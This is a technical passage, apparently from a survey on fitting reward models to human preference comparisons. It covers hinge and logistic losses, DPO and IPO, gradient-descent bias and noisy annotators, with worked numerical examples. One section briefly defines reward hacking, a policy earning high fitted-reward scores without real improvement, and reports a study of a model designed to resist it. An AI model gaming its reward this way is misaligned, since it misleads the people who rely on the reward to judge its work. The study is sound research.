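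Wirth and colleagues list a loss for comparisons inspired by this work. It is −z when the reward agrees with the answer and −2z when it doesn't, so a violation counts double. When answers are split, the average loss for positive gaps is (2 − 3p)z. If p is above two thirds, a larger gap always lowers the average loss, so only the cap limits the gap. If p is between one third and two thirds, the best gap is zero, so a 60% majority is treated as indifference.

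Both pairs in the hospital example have majorities above two thirds, so the result depends on the cap. If each weight must lie between −1 and 1, the best weights are (1, 1). If the length of the weight vector must not exceed 1, they are (0.447, 0.894), on the edge of the majority wedge, where the gap in pair A is zero. The choice of cap here determines whether an 8-to-2 majority has any influence.

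A simpler rule, which Wirth and colleagues attribute to Jain and co-workers, adds a multiple of the feature difference to the weights after each answer. It corresponds to the loss −z, with no extra penalty for violations. Starting from zero and using each of the twenty answers once, the rule gives weights proportional to (4, 10), which rank pair A in the wrong order. Pair B's larger majority raises the weight on care, and because the loss never levels off, that weight keeps rising even after pair B has the right sign.

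The hinge loss levels off. Jeon and colleagues cite Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) and Wirth and Fürnkranz (2014) for constraint-based comparison methods, and the survey by Wirth and colleagues classes both groups' work under the hinge loss. Part of the appeal was that existing software for ranking with support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes by as wide a margin as possible) could do the fitting.

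### Maximum-margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) applied the hinge loss to demonstrations in *Maximum Margin Planning*. They wanted a mobile robot to plan routes over open ground as a human expert would, and the expert could draw a good route more easily than write down the cost of each kind of terrain. Their method searches for weights under which the demonstrated route scores better than every other route by a margin.

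The margin depends on the alternative. A function L(y) measures how much route y differs from the demonstration, for instance by counting the map cells it visits that the expert's route didn't. A route with one different cell must be worse by at least 1, and a route with ten must be worse by at least 10. If f(y) is the feature total of route y and y* is the demonstration, the shortfall is

max over y of [w · f(y) + L(y)] − w · f(y*).

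The demonstration is one of the routes and has L = 0, so the shortfall is never negative. With a single alternative and L = 1, the shortfall reduces to max(0, 1 − z), the ordinary hinge loss.

The maximum covers a vast number of routes, but the algorithm doesn't have to list them. It adds L to the current reward and runs an ordinary route planner, which returns the highest-scoring alternative to the demonstration. The algorithm then moves the weights towards the demonstration's features and away from those of that alternative, and repeats. This is a large practical advantage over the Boltzmann model, whose denominator sums over every route.

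Ratliff and colleagues trained their method on one example route that kept to the road and, separately, on another that avoided it. The resulting behaviour differed accordingly on a part of the map not used in training. They also prove a bound on how far the planned routes stray from the expert's when problems arrive one at a time. They note that requiring the same margin from every alternative would make this bound much weaker.

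The full objective contains two choices that affect how inconsistent answers shape the fitted reward. One is whether to add up the shortfalls or their squares. Ratliff and colleagues present this as an option and used squares in their experiments. Suppose answers are split between two options with a margin of 1, and a share p of them favors the majority option. Squaring changes the best gap from 1, whatever the size of the majority, to 2p − 1, which grows with the majority.

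The other choice is the strength λ of a penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², on the length of the weight vector. Adding a small penalty to the average hinge loss over the twenty answers leaves the weights at (1, 1). The weights start to shrink once λ exceeds 0.3, and above 0.675 the fit ranks pair A the wrong way round. From 0.8 upwards, all the gaps are below 1, where the hinge is a straight line, and the weights point in the direction of (4, 10) again. As the penalty grows, the weights fitted with the logistic, exponential and squared losses approach the same direction, because each of these losses is close to a straight line near zero.

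### A hinge loss for language models

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used the hinge loss to train a language model on human comparisons without a separate stage of reinforcement learning. The log-probability that the model gives a response takes the place of the reward. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is

max(0, δ − log P(y⁺|x) + log P(y⁻|x)) − λ log P(y_ref|x).

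The last term keeps the model close to a reference response, y_ref. In the experiments, the margin δ was 1, so the hinge term became zero once the model made the preferred response e (about 2.7) times as probable as the rejected one.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using 64,000 human comparisons of summaries from other models. In one version, they trained directly on those comparisons. The loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer, and the researchers had to use something other than the loss to pick a good checkpoint. In another version, they trained a ranking model on the comparisons, sampled eight summaries per post from their own model and used the ranking model to determine which ones won. This version converged reliably.

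The ranking model scored the resulting summaries above human-written references in about 86% of cases, compared with 45% before this training. That figure is probably too high, since the training labels came from the same ranking model. Human ratings are better evidence, and in 66% of comparisons raters preferred the 770-million-parameter model to an earlier 6-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. With a reward model in place of the ranking model, the figure was 56%, which was not a significant difference. The new summaries were somewhat longer, and at equal length the two systems performed about equally.

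These results show that a hinge loss can work in practice. We can't tell from them whether it works better or worse than a logistic loss, because the two systems also differed in architecture, size and training procedure.

### Recovering the order or the probabilities

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two ideas from classification theory to describe what a loss can recover. A loss is classification-calibrated if its best gap always has the sign that matches the majority choice. A loss is suitable for class probability estimation, or "proper" in statistics, if the frequency p can be computed from the best gap.

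The hinge loss is calibrated but not proper, because a best gap of 1 could come from a majority of any size. The logistic, exponential and squared losses are calibrated and proper, because the formula for each one's best gap can be solved for p. The loss that counts violations double is not calibrated, because it has a kink at zero. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when its derivative at zero exists and is negative.

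For many uses, the fitted reward only needs to rank responses correctly. Nishimori and colleagues consider a developer who trains a model to score well on the fitted reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential function of its fitted reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the fitted reward ranks the responses correctly, this shifts probability towards better responses, so the expected true reward must rise.

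The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be small. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and the penalty has strength 1. If the fitted reward scores the better response 0.1 higher than the other, the probability of the better response rises to 52.5%. With a gap of 1, it rises to 73%.

Their Theorem 2 states that minimising any calibrated loss gives a reward function that ranks the options correctly, provided that the majority always prefers the better option and that every pair can appear in the data. In the proof, the fitted reward gap for each pair favours the option that the majority prefers, which is also the option with the higher true reward. But a reward function can't always give every pair the gap that minimises its loss, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

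People might pick X over Y 55% of the time, Y over Z 60% and X over Z 64.7%, which fits a Bradley-Terry model exactly. The hinge loss for each pair is lowest when the option chosen more often has a reward 1 higher than the other. All three pairs can't have this gap, because if X is 1 above Y and Y is 1 above Z, then X is 2 above Z. When people compare the three pairs equally often, the smallest total loss is 2.51, with X and Y level and both 1 above Z. Placing Y halfway between X and Z, with X still 1 above Z, would give the right order but a higher loss of 2.56. The hinge fit therefore gives X and Y the same reward even though people prefer X, however many answers are collected. The theorem needs the further condition that a single reward function can reach the best gap in every pair at once.

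Proper losses have a similar restriction. Nishimori and colleagues explain that a proper loss allows exact recovery of the reward if the link between rewards and probabilities is known. In the hospital example, the squared fit's gaps of 0.6 and 0.8 convert to frequencies of 80% and 90%, and a logistic link turns these into the Boltzmann gaps of 1.386 and 2.197. The conversion fails for the new pair, where the squared fit's gap of −0.13 converts to a 43% chance of picking the first trip, whereas the logistic fit gives 62%. The squared fit gives the right probabilities for the pairs in the data, but its linear reward extends them to the new pair through the wrong link.

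Nishimori and colleagues compared the logistic and hinge losses by training neural networks on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digit images, where higher digits had higher rewards and the answers contained Boltzmann errors. Without additional noise, networks trained with the logistic loss identified the larger digit in 89.8% of test pairs, and those trained with the hinge loss did so in 89.4%. Accuracy depends only on the order of the learned rewards, so this test could not have revealed a distortion in the gaps between them.

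### Classifiers that never see a pair

If only the order matters, the loss doesn't have to involve a reward gap. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) calls a reward order-consistent if it ranks responses as the true reward does. Any increasing transformation of the true reward is order-consistent. Someone who generates 500 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one (best-of-N sampling) would keep the same response with any of these rewards.

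Their alternative splits each comparison into two training examples, labelling the chosen response a winner and the rejected one a loser. An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from a single response, and its log-odds serve as the reward. This reward reflects how often a response beats a typical opponent, whereas Bradley-Terry models how often it beats a particular one.

In the hospital example, a classifier that could score each of the four trips freely would give the trips in pair A log-odds of 1.386 and −1.386, because one was chosen eight times out of ten and the other twice. The gap is 2.77, twice the logistic gap. The gap in pair B also doubles, so the implied direction of the weights is still 49.3°. The directions agree this closely only because each trip was compared with just one other. A mediocre trip compared only with terrible ones would score too high.

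Sun and colleagues also prove that a reward that agrees closely with the annotators will, with high probability, agree closely with the true order. The result requires agreement above 85%. Even a reward that ranks everything correctly disagrees with the annotators wherever they are wrong, so the guarantee applies only where annotators err less than 15% of the time. The staff member's answers narrowly miss the threshold, since no reward can agree with more than 17 of the 20, which is exactly 85%.

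The experiments by Sun and colleagues covered a much wider range, with more than 12,000 set-ups and six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without additional fine-tuning). The prompts came from two public data sets on helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used existing reward models as the annotators and added errors according to the Boltzmann formula, at rates from 5% to 38%. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry network, a classifier network of the same kind and a classifier built from decision trees, and judged each by the true reward of the response it scored highest out of 500.

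With 40,000 comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model outperformed the classifiers when fewer than 10% of the answers were wrong, but the classifiers' performance declined less as the error rate rose. In a separate test with annotator reliability held fixed, the classifiers did better at every data size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

The simulated annotators followed the Boltzmann model, so a wrong choice model cannot explain why the Bradley-Terry fits did worse. Using a likelihood that matches the noise guarantees accurate estimates only with enough data, and tens of thousands of noisy answers may be too few to train a network that accurately. Best-of-500 sampling also uses only the top of the ranking. A test that required trade-offs between prompts or between uncertain outcomes might have favoured Bradley-Terry, which estimates the size of the gaps between rewards.

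### Adding scores and replacing the logistic curve

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep the logistic loss but add another kind of data. They train one network with two outputs, using a logistic loss to fit the first to people's picks and a squared loss to fit the second to separate ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity. The ratings give the squared loss numerical targets, which it lacked in the fit to the twenty answers.

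They tested whether the combination resists reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores from a fitted reward without improving by the true standard. They took prompts from a different source than the training data and used a larger reward model as a proxy for the true standard. The joint model did better than a plain Bradley-Terry model and two methods designed to prevent reward hacking, both in best-of-N sampling with up to 405 responses per prompt and in reinforcement learning.

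Two separately trained models, one for picks and one for ratings, did not do as well as the joint network. In best-of-N sampling, their average did worse than the plain Bradley-Terry model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the weakness of the ratings model. In the joint network, the output trained on picks performed about as well alone as when averaged with the ratings output. The benefit therefore seems to come from the internal features that the two outputs share. This result supports collecting ratings more than it supports changing the loss on picks.

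*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the logistic curve itself. Its model gives each response a probability distribution over a short scale of whole-number ratings instead of a single reward. The probability of a pick is the chance that a rating drawn for the picked response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response:

P(pick) = Σ p(s) · P(rejected response's rating < s),

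where p(s) is the probability that the picked response gets rating s. The loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. With continuous Gumbel ratings of a fixed shape, this is the Bradley-Terry model again. Other shapes can represent disagreement, for example a response that some annotators love and others hate.

On four benchmarks for reward models, the 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2, compared with 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek. But the Bradley-Terry model scored higher on two of the four, by 68.3 to 63.9 and 66.7 to 66.1. The two systems started from different language models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

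The added flexibility makes the reward harder to infer from the picks. Suppose the first trip in pair A is rated 9 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, while the second is always rated 8. The first trip then wins 80% of the time, as observed, but has the lower average rating, 7.4. Ratings that are always 5 for the first trip, and 4 with probability 0.8 or 6 with probability 0.2 for the second, fit the picks equally well but give the first trip the higher average.

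To address this, the paper collects labels of good, normal or bad for some responses and trains the model to rate those responses in the matching part of the scale. For the 32-billion-parameter model, adding these labels lowered the benchmark average from 74.2 to 73.9. A better-anchored scale would have little effect on a benchmark that checks only which of two responses scores higher.

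## What happens when the answers never contradict each other

If the hospital's staff member had picked the first trip all ten times in both pairs, every direction in the wedge from 26.6° to 63.4° would be consistent with the answers under the constraint model. The Boltzmann model would have no best fit, because the log-odds of a unanimous pair are ln(10/0), which is infinite.

With weights of (1, 1), both gaps are 1 and the logistic loss over the twenty answers is 6.27. It falls to 2.54 at (2, 2), to 0.36 at (4, 4) and to 0.007 at (8, 8). If the weights strictly agree with every answer, doubling them doubles every gap, which always lowers the loss. The loss therefore approaches zero as the weights are scaled up, and no finite weights minimize it.

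### Where gradient descent goes

Most fitting software uses some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed that when a linear model can satisfy every answer, gradient descent makes the length of the weight vector grow without limit, but the vector's direction converges.

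Each answer pulls the weights towards its own feature difference, with a strength of about e^(−z) once its gap z is large. An answer with a gap of 10 pulls about 148 times as hard as one with a gap of 15. In the long run, only the answers with the smallest gaps affect the direction, and the weights turn until those smallest gaps are as large as possible for their length. This is the maximum-margin direction. It belongs to the shortest weight vector that gives every answer a gap of at least 1:

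minimise w₁² + w₂², subject to 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 and −w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1.

The solution is (1, 1), at 45°, so the Boltzmann fit ends up inside the constraint set, halfway across the wedge, in the same direction as the hinge fit.

The answers determine the constraint set, but the position within it depends on the design of the questions and the fit. If the trips in pair A had differed by (4, −2) instead of (2, −1), unanimous answers would have left the same wedge, but the maximum-margin direction would be 51.3°. Soudry and colleagues also note that other training algorithms converge to other limits, including the widely used Adam, which adapts its step sizes. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) show that the maximum-margin result holds for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, but not for losses with heavier tails.

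After t steps the loss is of order 1/t, but the distance between the weights' direction and the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks much more slowly, like 1/ln t. Suppose the staff member answers pair B 90 times and pair A 10 times, always picking the first trip. The limiting direction is still 45°, since repeating an answer adds no new inequality. But late in training the gap in pair B stays about ln 9, or 2.2, above the gap in pair A, so the weights lean towards care until both gaps are very large. By the time the direction is within one degree of 45°, the total loss has fallen from 69 to about 0.00000005.

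Soudry and colleagues use this slowness to explain why further training can improve a model that already classifies every training example correctly. The model can improve even while its loss on held-out data rises. As the weights grow, the few held-out answers that the model gets wrong produce a very large loss, even though there may be fewer of them.

### A bound on the weights

Limiting the length of the weight vector gives the loss a minimum. With ten unanimous answers to each pair, the limit leaves the direction at 45° and only fixes the scale. With 10 answers to pair A and 90 to pair B, it also changes the direction:

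| Maximum length of w | Fitted direction | Gap in pair A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.9° | −0.78 |
| 2 | 62.8° | 0.05 |
| 5 | 51.0° | 2.41 |
| 20 | 46.5° | 13.0 |
| No limit | tends to 45° | grows without limit |

When the length of the weight vector is capped at 1, the fitted reward contradicts all ten answers to pair A, even though many permitted weights agree with all 100 answers. A larger reward gap would lower the loss on any unanimous pair, but the cap limits the gaps, and the total logistic loss is lowest when nearly all of the length goes toward widening the gap for pair B. The fitted weights agree with every answer only when the cap exceeds about 1.93.

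A penalty on the length has a similar effect. Soudry and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Rosset and co-workers that the fitted direction approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. At any fixed penalty strength, the fit generally does not maximize the margin.

### Three options and an errorless judge

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues use the same effect to argue for their linear-programming method. A judge who never errs ranks three options, with a₃ best, a₂ second and a₁ worst. The data contain many comparisons of a₁ with a₂, a few of a₂ with a₃, and none of a₁ with a₃. Each option has its own reward, the three rewards sum to zero, and the reward vector has length at most 1. They prove that the bounded likelihood fit wrongly ranks a₂ above a₃ whenever the data contain more than 2e³ (about 40) times as many comparisons of a₁ with a₂ as of a₂ with a₃.

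With 98 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ and 2 of a₂ with a₃, the fitted rewards are:

| Option | Fitted reward |
|---|---|
| a₁ | −0.73 |
| a₂ | 0.68 |
| a₃ | 0.05 |

A robot that maximised this reward would choose a₂, although the judge preferred a₃ both times. The proof requires a factor of 40, but the order already flips at about 4.4 to 1, because a₂ and a₃ tie when the ratio is 1 + e^(3/√6).

More data in the same proportions would not help, because the fit depends only on those proportions. With 9,800 comparisons against 200, a₂ would still come first, even though the fitted model gives the 200 answers in favour of a₃ a combined probability of about 10⁻⁹². A researcher who checked the fit pair by pair would notice the problem immediately.

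The inequalities r(a₂) > r(a₁) and r(a₃) > r(a₂) give the right order however often each pair appears, but they must be strict. The proof by Kim and colleagues also allows a slack of zero, in which case a₂ and a₃ may have equal rewards.

The failure comes from fitting a Boltzmann model with a limit on the length of the reward vector to a judge who never errs. Such a judge's answers correspond to infinite Boltzmann gaps, which bounded rewards cannot produce, and the uneven counts determine which pair the fit gets wrong. Without the limit, gradient descent would tend towards rewards proportional to (−1, 0, 1), which rank all three options correctly. At 98 to 2, any limit above about 3.16 is loose enough to put a₃ first. If the judge made Boltzmann errors and the true rewards lay within the limit, the answer frequencies would correspond to permitted gaps, and enough answers to both pairs would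 recover those gaps despite the uneven counts.

The bound is hard to drop because the theory behind these likelihood methods depends on it. Kim and colleagues also consider pessimistic maximum likelihood (Zhu and co-workers, 2023), which scores each policy under the worst-case reward function among those close to the best fit. This is meant to protect against choosing options with little data. Here the method subtracts at least as much from a₃ as from a₂, because a₃ appears in fewer comparisons, so it also chooses a₂.

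### Direct preference optimisation

Language-model developers meet the same problem in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and co-workers introduced in 2023. The usual procedure has two stages, fitting a reward model and then training the language model on it with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, here called the reference model. DPO does both at once. Zeng and colleagues derive it from the formula for the best policy under that penalty. If η is the strength of the penalty,

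π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/η) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we take logarithms and subtract:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = η h, where h = ln[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − ln[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)].

The reward gap is now written in terms of the policy's own probabilities. DPO puts ηh into the logistic loss and adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model.

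If everyone prefers y₁ to y₂, the loss again keeps falling as the gap grows. Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that the optimal policy then gives y₂ a probability of zero whatever the value of η, so the penalty meant to keep the policy near the reference model has no effect on this optimum.

Truly unanimous preferences may be rare, but small samples often produce unanimous data. A pair with only one answer is always unanimous, and if 80% of people prefer y₁, three independent answers will all favour it 51% of the time.

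Azar and colleagues argue that the two-stage procedure suffers less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted. The differences between the rewards it assigns stay finite, so the penalty in the second stage still restrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses this unintended protection, though stopping training early can replace some of it.

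In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) confirm that the gap with the lowest expected loss is infinite when a preference is unanimous. Their main bounds on DPO's error assume that no such preferences occur. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) gives an error bound that remains finite but contains the factor e^(4R), where R is the largest reward allowed. Raising R from 1 to 3 multiplies that factor by about 3,000. Actual errors may grow much less than the bound, but it guarantees little when preferences are nearly unanimous.

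According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), DPO finds the closest match to the true preferences that the language model can represent, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. When the model can't match every pair, frequent pairs influence the result most, as in the example with three options.

### Where the probability goes

DPO's loss depends only on how the ratio between two responses' probabilities changes, so it doesn't determine where any probability they lose goes. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which the reference model produces y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never produces y₃. The data contain a single answer, a preference for y₁ over y₂. A policy that produces y₁ 10% of the time and y₃ 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss just as well as one that always produces y₁. Maximising a reward with a penalty for moving away from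 the reference model rules out y₃, because the penalty is infinite for a response the reference model never gives. Wills and colleagues note that both responses in a pair can lose probability while their ratio moves in the preferred direction.

Stopping early avoids infinite gaps but can leave the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response 90% and the preferred one 10%, and training moves them to 75% and 25%. The implicit gap is η ln 3, which is positive, so the answer counts as correctly fitted under the loss even though the policy still produces the rejected response three times as often. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes this as a negative target margin. DPO behaves like a smoothed hinge loss whose target margin is the reference model's log-ratio, which is negative whenever the reference model favours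 the rejected response.

### IPO's finite target

Azar and colleagues trace the runaway to the log-odds, which have no upper limit. They define a family of objectives that maximise the average of some increasing function Ψ of the preference probability, minus the penalty for leaving the reference model. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, using the log-odds as Ψ gives the same optimal policy as DPO and the two-stage procedure. Raising the preference probability from 98% to 99% then counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead uses the probability itself as Ψ, which can't exceed 1.

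For a single answer, this leads to the loss

(h − 1/(2η))².

The target for the reward gap z = ηh is always one half. This is the squared loss again, which penalises a reward for agreeing too strongly with the choices. That penalty is useful here because it keeps the best value of h finite. If a share p of people prefer y₁, that value is (2p − 1)/(2η), or 1/(2η) when everyone does.

The table shows the optimal probability of y₁ when the reference model gives two responses 50% each.

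| Share preferring y₁ | Penalty strength η | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 80% | 57% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 80% | 0.1 | 99.9999% | 95.3% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |

The penalty stays effective in IPO because a larger η always keeps the policy closer to the reference, but with a small η the policy can still be nearly deterministic. The third row also shows that DPO can produce an extreme policy even when people aren't unanimous. It turns odds of 4 to 1 among people into odds of 4¹⁰, about a million to one, in the policy.

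The squared target also fixes the problem in the example with three options. Rewards of (−0.5, 0, 0.5) give both observed pairs a gap of one half, so the loss is zero whether the counts are 98 and 2 or 50 and 50. These rewards have a length of 0.71, which is within the bound of 1. Because the target is finite, the two gaps no longer have to be traded off against each other to stay within the bound.

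The drawback is that IPO gives every answer the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO strengthens the training signal for pairs whose true gap is below one half and weakens it for pairs with a larger gap. If each pair has only one answer, IPO sets a target gap of one half whether the responses differ trivially in wording or one contains a dangerous factual error. IPO also doesn't constrain the unseen response y₃. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between two responses but not how far either one's probability moves from the reference.

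The experimental evidence is less specific than the mathematics. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that DPO tended to overfit in a small synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues, and that IPO could avoid this. Zeng and colleagues cite a comparison of real language models on a public data set about helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the judge. A model trained in two stages won 42% of the time, a DPO model won 30%, and the rest were ties. This fits the account by Azar and colleagues, but the two-stage model also learned from responses it generated during training, which could explain the difference equally well.

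### Testing the two fits

Kim and colleagues tested their inequalities against pessimistic maximum likelihood in random environments with ten states and two actions. In every state, one action had a true reward of 1.0 and the other 0.9. The judge compared 20-step trajectories of random behaviour. They ran 200 trials for each number of comparisons and measured how much the optimal behaviour under the inferred reward differed from the true optimum. The linear program's error fell rapidly as they added comparisons, and the likelihood method's error fell more slowly.

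The paper describes the judge inconsistently. The main text and the algorithm details at the end of Appendix H call the judge greedy, meaning errorless, but another paragraph of that appendix says the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. An errorless judge is much more plausible given the set-up. Two random trajectories typically differ in return by only about 0.2, so a Boltzmann judge with β = 1 would pick the better one about 54% of the time. A reward with 20 free values can usually fit only about 40 answers this close to random. Soon after that, the linear program, which required a strict gap of 0.01, would have had no solution.

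If the judge made no errors, the answers fit the choice model that the linear program assumes, but not the one its competitor assumes. The competitor also had a bound of 1, and a bounded Boltzmann fit to errorless answers is what fails in the three-option example. The result is good evidence that such a fit learns slowly from errorless answers, but it doesn't show which method would do better with a person who sometimes errs.

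*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses a different kind of judge for each fitting method. In its system, two language models, one acting as a stakeholder and one as a facilitator, first agree on a short list of features for a task. The system then creates pairs of trajectories by drawing feature values at random, asks the judge which is better, and fits a linear reward to the answers. It uses a linear program when the judge never errs and a logistic loss when the judge makes Boltzmann errors. In the second case, the researchers scaled the true reward so that the judge's average probability of picking the better trajectory was 0.9.

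Both versions draw many candidate pairs and ask about the most uncertain one, but they define uncertainty differently. For errorless answers, the algorithm finds the smallest and largest gap that any reward in the constraint set gives to a pair. The pair's score is the distance between these two values if they have opposite signs, and zero if they have the same sign, because the answer is then already known.

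In the hospital example with unanimous answers and each weight between −1 and 1, a pair with feature difference (1, 1) scores zero because every remaining reward favours the first trip. For the pair with difference (−9, 8), the reward gap ranges from about −5 to 3.5, so the pair scores about 8.5, and either answer would cut the wedge at 48.4°. A pair that the judge has already answered also scores zero, so this rule normally never repeats a pair to check the answer.

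For Boltzmann answers, the algorithm trains ten neural networks on the data so far and scores a pair by the variance of their predicted probabilities. If half the networks predict 10% and half predict 90%, the variance is 0.16. If all ten predict 50%, the variance is zero, even though the answer is unpredictable. The algorithm therefore selects pairs where more data could resolve the networks' disagreement and avoids pairs that are uncertain only because the two options are close. Since the networks never become completely certain, it can also select the same pair again.

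Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used simulators of pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two true reward functions for each. They measured the rank correlation between the learned and true rewards over 500 trajectories, where 1 means identical rankings. When the true reward was the average speed of all vehicles, 1,000 errorless answers and 2,000 Boltzmann answers both gave a correlation of 0.90, with a standard error of 0.09. With Boltzmann answers, the correlation was 0.73 and 0.94 for the two pandemic rewards and 0.74 and 0.71 for the two insulin rewards.

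The tie on traffic is weak evidence that the two approaches perform equally well, because with three random seeds and that standard error, a moderate difference would have gone unnoticed. The Boltzmann version also had twice as many answers, which is reasonable because an answer that is wrong 10% of the time carries only about half as much information about which option is better as one that is never wrong. Each judge was paired with a matching fit and a matching rule for choosing questions, so the experiment shows that both approaches can work when their assumptions hold, but it doesn't measure what happens when a researcher picks the wrong one.

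The errors may even have helped the logistic fit by keeping its weights finite. Its final stage used no penalty on the weights, so consistent answers would have sent them towards infinity. But 2,000 answers with frequent mistakes almost certainly include contradictions, which prevent this. The linear program can return any reward that satisfies the inequalities, including one at the edge of the wedge, whereas gradient descent on the logistic loss would at least move towards the middle.

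Changing the features had a larger measured effect than anything in this comparison. Replacing the designed features with the simulator's raw observations lowered the Boltzmann version's scores on the insulin rewards from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07.

In a further test, a language model answered the questions after reading a written description of the goals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the errorless model may suit a language model's answers better than Bradley-Terry, which was developed for people. They asked each question three times and kept the majority answer. With a realistic description, this method reached a correlation of 0.85 on one insulin reward, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward function directly. On the traffic reward that balances speed against safe distances, its correlation was near zero, while writing the reward function directly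 gave 0.27.

Majority voting removes contradictions within a pair before they reach the linear program, but it can't remove a mistake the language model makes every time.

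## Answers flipped at random, and losses that tolerate them

In the Boltzmann model, people rarely get easy questions wrong. Inattentive people do. Someone who presses the wrong button, or answers without watching the videos, errs as often on an easy pair as on a hard one. This is flip noise: each answer comes out reversed with a fixed probability ε, the flip rate, whatever the reward gap. (In the constraint model, ε stood for the slack.)

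Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, define both kinds of noise. One data set contains random flips at rate ε. In the other, the person picks the better response with probability σ(gap/ω), which is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/ω. If ω is 1, the person errs 27% of the time when the gap is 1 and 2% of the time when it is 4. A judge with a flip rate of 10% errs 10% of the time whatever the size of the gap.

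### What a logistic fit does with flips

Suppose a judge ranks A above B and B above C, and answers correctly apart from 10% flips. The judge compares all three pairs equally often. Taken alone, each pair asks for a gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. But the gap between A and C has to equal the other two gaps added together. If each adjacent gap is a, the logistic loss is lowest when

σ(a) + σ(2a) = 1.8,

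which gives a ≈ 1.63. The fitted model then predicts 16% errors on the adjacent pairs and 4% on A and C, when the true rate is 10% on all three. More answers would not help.

The fitted order is right, but the sizes of the fitted gaps are an artefact, because the answers would look the same whether the judge's real gaps were 1 and 1 or 1 and 100. If the judge is never asked to compare A and C, each fitted gap between adjacent options rises to 2.20.

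These invented sizes can reverse a preference. Suppose a second member of the hospital's staff has weights of (1, 1) on time saved and care, and a flip rate of 10%. She compares trips that differ only by ten units of time saved, and trips that differ only by one unit of care. She errs 10% of the time on both, so the logistic fit gives both pairs a gap of 2.20 and returns weights of (0.22, 2.20). If one trip saves three more units of time than another and has one less unit of care, its true advantage is 2, but its fitted advantage is −1.54.

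Flips also hide the rare mistakes that a Boltzmann fit uses to estimate a large gap. *CoAct* (2026) proves that at a flip rate of ε, at most (1 − 2ε)² of the statistical information about the reward survives, which is 64% when ε is 10%. For large gaps, much less survives than this limit suggests. Estimating a gap of 9 with a standard error of 0.5 took about 32,000 answers without flips. With a known flip rate of 5%, it would take about 15 million, according to the formula used in the proof.

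If only the order of the options matters, ordinary losses can tolerate many flipped answers. Im and Li prove this for the logistic, squared and hinge losses, in a setting where the examples form two clusters with opposite preferences and training stops after a limited number of steps. When the clusters are well separated, the model misranks few new pairs for any flip rate up to one half minus a margin that shrinks roughly like √(ln N / N) as the number of examples N grows. Training needs far more data when the clusters are less separated.

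### Building the flip rate into the fit

The obvious repair is to add flips to the choice model. If a person chooses by the Boltzmann formula and the answer then flips with probability ε, the probability of the recorded pick is

ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(z),

where z is again the reward of the picked option minus that of the rejected one. Christiano and co-workers used a version of this in 2017, when they trained agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random. Half of those random answers would be right by luck, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%. The negative logarithm of the probability never exceeds −ln ε, which is 3.0 here, so no single mistake can cost the fit more than that.

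For the hospital's twenty answers, the assumed rate changes the result a good deal:

| Assumed flip rate | Gap in pair A | Gap in pair B | Direction of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 2.197 | 49.3° |
| 5% | 1.609 | 2.833 | 50.2° |
| 10% | 1.946 | grows without limit | tends to 63.4° |

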